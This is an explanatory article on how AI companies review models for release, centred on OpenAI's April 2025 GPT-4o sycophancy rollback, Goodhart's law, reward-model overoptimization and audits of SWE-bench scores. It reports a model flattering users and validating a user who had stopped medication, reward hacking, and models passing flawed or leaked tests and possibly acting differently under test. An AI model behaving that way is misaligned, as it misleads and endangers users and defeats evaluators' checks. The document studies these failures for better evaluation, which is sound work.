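# When evaluation scores and expert testers disagree about releasing an AI model

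## What a release review looks at, and how OpenAI's failed in April 2025

Companies that build AI models train many more versions than they release. A candidate model is a finished version that a company might offer to the public. In a release review, the company checks the candidate and decides whether to release it. Reviewers look at scores on fixed sets of tasks, tests for dangerous behaviour, the responses of a small number of real users, and the impressions of experienced people who have spent time talking to the model. These can disagree, and the decision is difficult when the measured results are good but the expert testers are uneasy.

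In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to decide on a release when its evaluation scores and expert testers disagreed, and it made the wrong decision. It released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users got by default, and withdrew it within days because the model flattered people and endorsed almost anything they told it. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. Most of what the public knows about the decision comes from two accounts. One is OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. The other is a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The accounts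 differ slightly in ways that bear on what went wrong.

### How a chat model gets updated

A chat model begins as a base model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further to give people useful answers. OpenAI describes two stages of this training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to a prompt, and the training system rates them and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

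The ratings come from reward signals, which are scores for some quality the developer wants. OpenAI uses several at once and says that "each one has its quirks". They measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, the company's published statement of how its models should behave. The choice of signals and their weights shape the model's final behaviour.

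OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness between the model's launch in May 2024 and the post-mortem a year later. For each update, engineers tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated that model for launch.

### What each check is for

An offline evaluation is a fixed set of prompts or tasks that a developer scores without live users. A benchmark is an offline evaluation that is shared or public. OpenAI's offline evaluations cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. A great advantage of these evaluations is that they can be repeated with the same questions for every candidate model. OpenAI treats the results as a proxy, or stand-in measure, for how useful the model will be, but they cover only what somebody thought to test.

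OpenAI calls its safety evaluations "blocking" because a candidate model that does poorly on them does not launch. In early 2025 they mostly covered direct harms by a malicious user and the model's answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. For its most capable models, OpenAI also tested whether the release could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and used red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack the model to find its failures. It also evaluated hallucination (confident invention) and deception, but more to track progress than to hold back a launch. Most of this testing was designed for danger that comes from the user. It can easily miss a model that talks a trusting user into a bad decision, because nobody in that conversation means any harm.

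In expert testing, experienced people use the candidate in an open-ended way and report what they notice. OpenAI informally calls its version "vibe checks". Its testers are model designers who know the Model Spec well and try to catch what automated evaluations and user trials miss. OpenAI acknowledges that the work involves "judgment and taste". An expert tester can notice a fault that nobody anticipated, which no fixed test can do, but may be able to report it only as a feeling.

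An A/B test gives random groups of users different versions of a model and compares average results. OpenAI runs a small one after it has run its safety checks and believes a candidate model is probably an improvement. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, choices between two responses shown side by side, and usage patterns. This check comes closest to real use. It also reduces thousands of conversations to a few averages, so reviewers learn which version users liked but little about what the model did that they liked.

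### Goodhart's law

Most of these checks produce a number, and a number tends to become a less reliable measure once people work towards it. Charles Goodhart described this problem in a 1975 paper for the Reserve Bank of Australia, when he was an adviser at the Bank of England, according to Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

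Goodhart's remark was about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Money can be counted in several ways, and each country tended to pick the count that had so far tracked national income most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the counts that the banks had chosen as targets, as Goodhart recalls in an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). He meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line", and says that it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The wording most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, which is about the audit of British universities.

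Goodhart gives two reasons for the effect. The people under control change their behaviour to meet the target. The authority that set the target also wants to show success, so it may change its own conduct or overlook manipulation by others. Both have counterparts in AI development. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that raises the reward, including behaviour the reward's designers didn't foresee, even if the model has no intention to cheat. The developer has a launch date and wants good scores. Even without training on a score, a team that builds many candidates and keeps the highest scorer selects partly for real quality and partly for whatever else raises that score.

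The law describes a tendency, which gives reviewers a reason to ask whether someone had been optimizing for the measure behind any impressive result. They can't use it to work out how much optimization a given measure can withstand, and citing it is not enough to justify dismissing an inconvenient benchmark.

### The April update

By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure inside OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the next GPT-4o update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers created many slightly different versions to make the model better at science, coding and vaguer traits such as intuition. They had also been improving its memory, the feature that carries information from a user's past conversations into new ones.

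The engineers narrowed the candidates to the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, then A/B tested them. Staff called one of these HH. Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred HH's answers to those of the other versions and returned to it on more days.

HH still had to pass a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A team member told the Times that the team had said HH felt off. Its replies did too much to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

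OpenAI says it considered whether to withhold the update, despite positive evaluations and A/B results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it.

OpenAI rolled out the update from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". In its release notes, OpenAI described better problem-solving in science and mathematics and "subtle changes" to how the model responded.

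Users found them obvious. One asked, mockingly, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a review by four former US government technologists, collects several much worse reports. In one, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth so clearly. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

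OpenAI spent the weekend watching early usage and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's first message. This was a quick change to make because it required no retraining. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) published a comparison of the two prompts. In the old one, OpenAI instructed the model to "match the user’s vibe"; in the new one, it instructed the model to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, had publicly said that the original system message had unintended effects, and Willison first presented the old phrase as the cause. He then added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed that the phrase was not to blame, and that the new prompt was a stopgap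 while the company restored the earlier model.

OpenAI began the full rollback on Monday 28 April and spread it over around 24 hours to keep the service stable. Free users had the older model back by 29 April, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The episode lasted about five days from first rollout to completed rollback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the episode.

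### What had gone wrong in training

In that short explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its post-mortem a few days later, it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believed that this, combined with the other changes, weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new signal probably encouraged sycophancy just as the primary signal was restraining it less.

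OpenAI also thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have tipped the model over in combination. A toy calculation shows how that can happen. The numbers here are invented, and OpenAI has not published its reward formula. Suppose the total reward for an answer is

R = p + w × t

where p is the primary score, t is the score from thumbs votes, and w is the weight on those votes. A frank answer gets p = 0.8 and t = 0.4. A flattering answer gets p = 0.5 and t = 0.9. With no weight on votes, the frank answer leads by 0.3. Each increase in w eats into that lead, which equals 0.3 − 0.5w and disappears at w = 0.6.

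If the engineers choose w = 0.4, the frank answer still leads by 0.1, and a test of this change alone finds nothing wrong. Suppose another change, perhaps to the training data, takes 0.15 off the frank answer's lead. On its own, that change leaves a lead of 0.15, so it passes too. But if both changes go into one model, the lead becomes 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.15 = −0.05, and training now rewards flattery. Reviewers therefore need to run their behavioural checks on the final combined candidate, because it can fail even when each change has passed separately.

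OpenAI's diagnosis is plausible and comes from the only people with access to the training runs, but the company hedged it throughout. It called the diagnosis an "early assessment" and said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, with no evidence of a broad increase. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries were blunter. They said the teams that examined HH had found one cause, which was that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Retraining the model without the thumbs signal would show directly whether the flattery went away, but OpenAI reported no such experiment in either post.

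It is also unclear how new the signal was. After reading the post-mortem, Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the votes this way before, despite collecting them for a couple of years. But OpenAI had said in its shorter post that it ordinarily uses thumbs feedback to teach its models. Earlier updates may have used the votes in a weaker or less direct way, but the company has not explained this.

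The new signal also compromised the A/B test. OpenAI trained HH partly on thumbs votes and then judged it partly on thumbs votes. Such training should be expected to raise approval, so HH's win was weaker evidence than it would have been if training had not used that measure. HH also did better on daily return visits, a separate measure, but a chatbot that flatters people and prolongs conversations may well bring them back more often. The return rate therefore could not distinguish a more useful model from a more ingratiating one.

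The plainest failure was that OpenAI had no release evaluation that tracked sycophancy. It was researching related problems, such as mirroring (imitating the user) and emotional reliance, but had not yet made any of that work part of the release process. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the document had an entire section on the subject, and that OpenAI had deployed a model which "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had already developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

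OpenAI's statement that its offline evaluations "generally looked good" is true but gives almost no information about sycophancy. None of those evaluations tested for it, so the results would have been the same whether or not the model was sycophantic. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler agrees that OpenAI should have had a sycophancy test, but also asks what it would have shown. For a score to affect a release decision, there has to be a threshold and someone willing to act on it.

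### Two accounts of what the testers said

OpenAI and the Times agree that the candidate scored well, that users liked it, and that OpenAI released it on the basis of those results even though some testers were uneasy. They disagree about how much of that unease the testers had put into words.

OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn’t explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some indicated that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company acknowledged that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, according to three employees, the Model Behavior team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Their article places this before the decision to release.

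Suppose OpenAI's account is accurate. Then the people deciding had two sets of encouraging numbers, along with a discomfort that nobody had connected to a particular harm or rule. Launching was still a mistake, but an understandable one. The process had failed earlier, when no one asked the testers which responses felt off or compared those responses with the Model Spec. The obvious fixes are to get more detailed feedback from testers and to build the missing evaluation.

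The decision looks worse in the Times's account. In that account, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had correctly identified the fault before launch, and the model was supposed to avoid that fault under OpenAI's own rules. The company would then have been weighing a known breach of those rules against a gain in user preference and in the number of users returning daily. More measurement might have helped by showing how bad the breach was, but the central problem would be that the right people had the right diagnosis and lacked the authority to stop the release. OpenAI's later promise to let behavioural problems block a launch addresses that problem more directly than it addresses the one in OpenAI's own account.

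OpenAI and the Times's sources both had an interest in how these events were described. OpenAI was writing about its own decision within a week of the rollback, and it chose the phrase "explicitly flagged" carefully. The Times's sources, some of them anonymous, spoke months later, when OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits, and people who had doubts before a failure tend to remember them as stronger than they were. Still, three employees mentioned the Slack channel, and people are less likely to misremember whether a channel existed than what the mood was.

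Both accounts could also be literally true. Team members might have discussed sycophancy by name in the Slack channel, while the summary that reached the decision-makers mentioned only tone. Or the channel might have concerned GPT-4o in general, in which case it would be covered by OpenAI's admission about earlier discussions. These explanations are consistent with both sources, but they are guesses. Georgetown Law listed what outsiders could not establish as of July 2025: who authorised the release, what approval process applied, what threshold the candidate had to meet, and what internal reports of sycophancy existed. The Times investigation that November did not identify who made the final decision either.

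The order of the checks may also have mattered. According to the Times, the vibe check came after HH had already won the A/B test, so testers who objected had to show why the company should give up a measured gain. OpenAI does not say in its post-mortem which came first. If the Times has the order right, the testers' remark would probably have counted for more a week or two earlier, when the company was still considering several candidates and could easily have chosen another.

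### The version that came back

The rollback restored a version that staff called GG, which OpenAI had released in late March. Judging by the date, this was almost certainly the 27 March update, which OpenAI described in its release notes as "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". According to the same notes, early testers thought it better understood the intent behind their prompts.

GG was sycophantic too. On the Sunday of the crisis, Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" in a post quoted in BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries confirm that these updates included GG, and report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because the March version had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI told the public that users now had a model with "more balanced" behaviour, which was true compared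 with HH.

A review that compares each candidate only with the version before it can miss this kind of drift. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewers accept any update that raises the rate of sycophantic answers by no more than 4 percentage points, and five updates in a row each raise it by 3. All five pass, but the rate ends up 15 points higher than at the start. An ordinary A/B test has the same limitation, because it measures the difference between two versions and does not show whether both are bad. Expert testers can also miss the drift if months of daily use have made the current model's manner seem normal. The remedy is to compare each candidate with a fixed standard, either an older version that reviewers trust or an absolute limit that stays the same as the product changes.

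OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, brought it back after users objected, and retired it in February 2026 (*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of both models in the ChatGPT interface, found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o and more likely to push back. But in the same tests GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn, and it was more likely to be sycophantic than to push back. A review that checked only whether GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o would have recorded a clear success despite these results.

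## Checking whether a benchmark score still measures what it should

When a candidate model scores well on a benchmark, a reviewer should find out whether the company trained the model to raise that score or used the score to pick this candidate from a larger batch. If it did neither, the result is close to what an outsider would get by testing the model for the first time.

Training a model on a measure weakens its score as evidence the most. Selecting the highest-scoring model does less damage because it doesn't change the model, but the winning score will usually overstate how good the model is. OpenAI used thumbs votes to train HH and evaluation scores to select it.

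People can also let a benchmark score influence training decisions without noticing. A team that never trains on a benchmark may still select its training data by watching which mixture raises the score. Public test questions also get into training text by accident. A "no" to the question "did we train on this?" is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. It is better to ask for every decision in which anyone looked at the score.

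### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimization can break the link between a proxy and a goal. They often occur together, but each needs a different check.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A proxy never exactly matches the quality it stands for, so picking the highest score also favors candidates whose scores overstate that quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about AI agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In a release review, this happens whenever a team builds many candidates and keeps the top scorer. It affects every inexact measure, but it is the easiest variant to correct for because a reviewer can estimate how much to discount the score.

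In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example involving reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. The chat model then learns to write answers longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps. The researchers had seen this in their own experiments. To catch this kind of failure, reviewers should read the highest-scoring outputs, where the proxy is most likely to have gone wrong.

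Causal Goodhart happens when a team acts on something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Suppose better coding models also format their answers neatly, and a benchmark gives credit for neat formatting. A team could fine-tune its model on formatting and gain several points without improving the code. The reviewer should ask how the change was supposed to make the model better, apart from raising the score.

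Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party that knows the measure and uses that knowledge for its own aims. A data supplier whose fee depends on benchmark gains has a reason to include near-copies of the questions in its data. A company can enter many private variants of a model on a public leaderboard and publish only the best. The second party could also be the model, if it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 study were too weak for such strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models. The usual protection is to withhold some questions from everyone who would benefit from a good score.

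### How much to discount a winning score

Suppose each candidate's score S is its true quality Q plus noise N, and the noise has nothing to do with quality. Measure everything from the average candidate, so that the averages of S, Q and N are all zero. If Q and N both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected quality of a candidate that scores s is

E[Q | S = s] = s × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(N))

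where var is the variance, or squared standard deviation. The formula is the straight line that best predicts quality from score. The slope of that line is the covariance of Q and S divided by the variance of S. Because the noise is independent of quality, the covariance is just var(Q), and the variance of S is var(Q) + var(N).

If quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 20 candidates has an expected score of 1.87 × 1.41, or about 2.64. Noise makes up half the variance in scores, so that candidate's expected quality is half its expected score, about 1.32. If the company retests it on fresh questions, the expected score is also about 1.32, and the company might wrongly conclude from the drop that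 the model had got worse.

Choosing by score was still worthwhile, because a random pick would have had an expected quality of 0. A perfect judge would have found a candidate with a quality of 1.87. The mistake is to treat the winner's score of 2.64 as its quality. With 200 candidates, the winner's expected score rises to 3.88 and its expected quality to 1.94, so searching more candidates finds a better model, but its score overstates its quality by more.

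The discount matters most when reviewers compare the winner with the model already in use. If they retest the old model but keep the winner's original score, the comparison favours the new model even when the two are equally good. The team can avoid this by setting some questions aside before the search begins and scoring both models on them after it has chosen. A longer test also helps. If the noise comes only from the choice of questions, using four times as many would halve its standard deviation, and the winner would then have an expected score of 2.09 and an expected quality of 1.67.

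Reviewers seldom know the two variances, but they can estimate the ratio in the formula by scoring all the candidates on two separate sets of similar questions and calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. However, this estimate counts anything that raises scores on both sets as quality. If both sets give credit for long answers, the correlation will be high, and long-windedness will count as quality.

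### How optimization can make a model worse

Under the assumptions above, a higher score never means lower expected quality. Gao and colleagues point this out because in their experiments quality eventually fell while the score kept rising, which normally distributed noise could not explain.

An invented example shows how such a fall can happen. Suppose one response in 1,000 is nonsense that triggers a bug in the scoring program and gets a perfect score. A system that generates 10 responses and keeps the highest scorer will pick such a response about 1% of the time. A system that generates 10,000 will do so almost every time, so nearly all its output will be nonsense. Rare but very large scoring errors therefore do little harm until selection becomes heavy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove more generally, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that whether over-optimizing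 a measure is merely useless or actually harmful depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how common very large errors are.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human raters and called its score the gold, or true, reward. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements to serve as the proxy. They then optimized a GPT-3 model against the proxy and tracked the gold reward. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, a simpler method in which the model writes n answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

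With both methods the gold reward first rose and then fell. For best-of-n it closely followed

R = d(a − b × d)

where R is the gain in gold reward over the original model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The quantity d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original spread of answers. For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n and equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and is back to zero at d = a/b. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak comes at d = 1.25, which means keeping the best of about 12 answers. At d = 2.5, or the best of about 1,400, the chosen answer is on average no better than one picked at random.

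The researchers chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results for n up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was d(a − b × log d). Larger reward models and more comparison data both reduced the damage. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but in these experiments it worked no better than stopping the training early. The researchers cautioned that this could depend on their settings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to distrust the penalty: it does not protect against reward errors with heavy tails.

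The main weakness of the 2022 experiments is that the "true" reward was itself a model's score. They measured the gap between a small reward model and a large one, so they missed any errors the large one made about human preferences. Later work supports the broad finding but gives less reason to treat the curve as a general law. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied methods that train a model directly on human preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit. Quality still rose and then fell, and many runs peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

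*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that as optimization increases under best-of-n and similar methods, true quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The abstract calls the rise and fall "inevitable", but the paper's theorem establishes only that quality changes direction at most once. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that a flawed proxy need not eventually do harm. If a scorer gives every answer exactly 10 points too many, it still ranks the answers perfectly, so selecting on its scores is safe. Errors matter when they affect which answer ranks first. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using simulated rewards. When the proxy misjudged the best answers, results looked acceptable under light optimization and collapsed under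 heavy optimization.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose training score, a proxy reward, rose while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. After training, the model got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 changed in the other direction. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon, so a reviewer who skimmed them might well have thought the model had improved.

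How hard a team can safely optimize against a proxy depends partly on how much preference data it has. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the 2022 design with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula, the 500-fold increase in data across this range raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%. The study used no human raters and trained no chat model against the proxy, so the exact rate may not apply to a commercial product. Still, the result gives a team reason to doubt that doubling its ratings would let it optimize twice as hard.

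The training score rises on both sides of the peak, so a reviewer cannot use it to determine which side a candidate is on. To find out, the team needs to test checkpoints from several points in training on a measure it did not optimize. If an earlier checkpoint does better on that measure, it may be the better release despite its lower reward.

### Code that passes its tests but that maintainers would reject

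Coding benchmarks seem the hardest kind to game, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. The best evidence on what passing means comes from a March 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. The benchmark contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug or missing feature and writes a change to the code. An automated grader then runs tests the model has not seen.

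In real projects, a change like this arrives as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 pull requests written by five AI models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know whether a human or an AI had written each one. For the main analysis, they saw only changes that had passed the automated grader, and METR counted the rest as failures.

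Maintainers disagree with each other and sometimes with their own past decisions, so a rejection does not prove the code was bad. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided every model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

After that correction, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rates, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for noise. The two average gaps imply a slightly lower figure of about two in five, because they correspond to a pass rate of about 58% and an adjusted merge rate of about 33%. The correction also assumes that maintainers wrongly reject AI code as often as human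 code, which METR could not test.

Some rejections were for code quality, such as a verbose solution or a disregard for the project's conventions. In more serious cases, the change broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem despite passing every test. The mix of reasons varied between models. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, but the grader could not detect this difference. Merge rates also seemed to improve more slowly than pass rates, by 9.6 points a year, but METR treats this as weak evidence because it depends on which models are in the sample.

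METR cautions that the study does not establish a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise the work, and better instructions might fix many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they would normally have. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the results don't justify subtracting 24 points from a current model's score. The finding that should last is that passing the benchmark's tests is a different standard from being good enough to use, and the gap between the two can be large.

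METR had found the same problem on a smaller scale in its 2025 *Research Update*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the attempts and judged none ready to merge. They estimated that even those that passed the tests needed 26 more minutes of work on average.

A developer can run a small version of this study before a release. Experienced people review, say, 50 outputs that the grader passed, mixed with some human work of known quality, without knowing which is which. If they accept half of the 50 outputs, the true acceptance rate is probably between about 36% and 64%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that a 90% pass rate does not mean 90% of the work is usable.

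### What the audits of SWE-bench found

Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures the quality its name suggests. It differs from reliability, which is whether a test gives the same result when repeated. SWE-bench Verified could rank models in the same order every time and still measure how well they guess what a particular set of tests requires.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to repair an earlier benchmark with this problem. Three experts checked each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports the results. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's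 o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

Most of the flawed problems had tests that were too narrow or too wide. One narrow test imported a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description, so a correct solution failed if it used any other name. Another problem's tests were too wide because they came from a change that had fixed three separate issues, but the model got a description of only one. The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, where flaws are most likely. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If no model could solve any of those, the highest possible score would be about 84%, which leaves little room for a better model to score above 80.9%.

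OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of certain problems or their official fixes, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description left out. The audit did not estimate how many points this contamination adds to a score.

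OpenAI had a competitive interest in recommending that the industry stop reporting SWE-bench Verified, since Anthropic's models had led on it for most of its history. But OpenAI published its examples and included its own model among the contaminated ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

METR assumed that maintainers would also reject every change that failed the grader. When it checked a few such failures, it found a wrongly rejected solution for only 1 of 27 issues. OpenAI's audit suggests that wrongful rejections are more common, at least on hard problems. Both findings can be true, because METR's check was small and not random, and some of the solutions that a flawed test rejects may still be incorrect. If METR did undercount wrongful rejections, the true gap between graders and maintainers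 is somewhat smaller than 24 points.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. Five months later, it audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A review by AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, and a separate review by software engineers put the share at 34.1%. OpenAI's own estimate was about 30%. This time some of the faults helped the models, because some tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

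On SWE-bench Pro, a model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would score about 70%, but the best model scored 80.3%. It must have passed some of the broken tasks, perhaps because the tests checked too little or because it guessed an unstated requirement. Either way, part of a very high score on the benchmark reflects something other than good engineering. If a candidate model scores higher than the sound tasks alone would allow, reviewers should check how it did so before relying on the score.

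Overly strict tests lower a score, while leaked answers and tests that check too little raise it. These effects do not cancel out, because the size of each depends on the model. SWE-bench Verified had these faults even though three experts had approved every problem. Reading a sample of passes and failures for each major release takes longer than reading the total score, but both audits found the faults this way.

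### Why benchmarks are still worth running

These problems don't justify deciding releases on expert testers' impressions alone. METR says it is not arguing against using benchmarks to compare models. Automated tests run quickly and need no reviewer, and their results can be compared across candidates in a way that testers' impressions cannot.

Benchmarks can also detect small regressions that testers would almost certainly miss. Suppose an update raises the rate of some serious error from 1% to 3%. A tester who tries 30 relevant prompts has a 74% chance of seeing no errors from the old model and a 40% chance with the new one, so a session without errors is weak evidence of which model was tested. On 5,000 test questions, the expected number of errors rises from 50 to 150, a difference far too large to be chance. This example is hypothetical, but the same arithmetic applies to any fault that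 is uncommon and easy to recognise automatically.

A flawed benchmark can still serve as a guardrail metric, a measure that must not get worse whatever happens to the one the team is trying to improve. This works particularly well between versions of the same model, where most of the benchmark's flaws stay the same. Optimizing for a benchmark mostly inflates its scores (Goodhart's law), so a fall is harder to dismiss than a rise. If a candidate drops five points on a benchmark that its developers wanted to raise, someone should read the newly failed tasks before the release. The cause may be harmless, for example if the developers removed leaked questions from the training data.

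## Reading preference votes and A/B tests

Benchmarks can't show whether people like using a model, so developers collect preference votes (a choice between two responses, or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one) and run A/B tests. A/B tests randomly assign users to versions, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the model. They therefore give the most direct evidence in a release review of a model's effects in real use.

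An A/B test measures only the average response of the sampled users, during the test, on the metrics the developer recorded, so it can miss several kinds of fault. People can like a response that leaves them worse off, such as praise for a bad business plan. A serious harm can affect so few users that it barely changes the average. Some effects, such as a user gradually ceasing to ask friends for advice, take weeks to appear, and a test of a few days will miss them. If the developer logs only votes and visits, a model that has stopped correcting false beliefs will look no worse than one that still corrects them, and it may look better.

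### Why flattery wins votes

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that people reward flattery. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful response, and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of being picked when the others stayed the same. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors. The effect was modest, since no feature changed the chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be picked.

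The same researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and asked crowdworkers to choose between an answer that corrected the mistake, with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that endorsed it. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging somebody else's mistake, whereas voters in a real product hold the mistaken belief themselves, so the experiment may well understate how often people prefer flattery.

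Those experiments recorded which answers people chose. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, also measured how the answers affected the people who read them. The 2025 preprint reported two experiments with 1,604 participants. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, and the researchers registered their analysis plans in advance.

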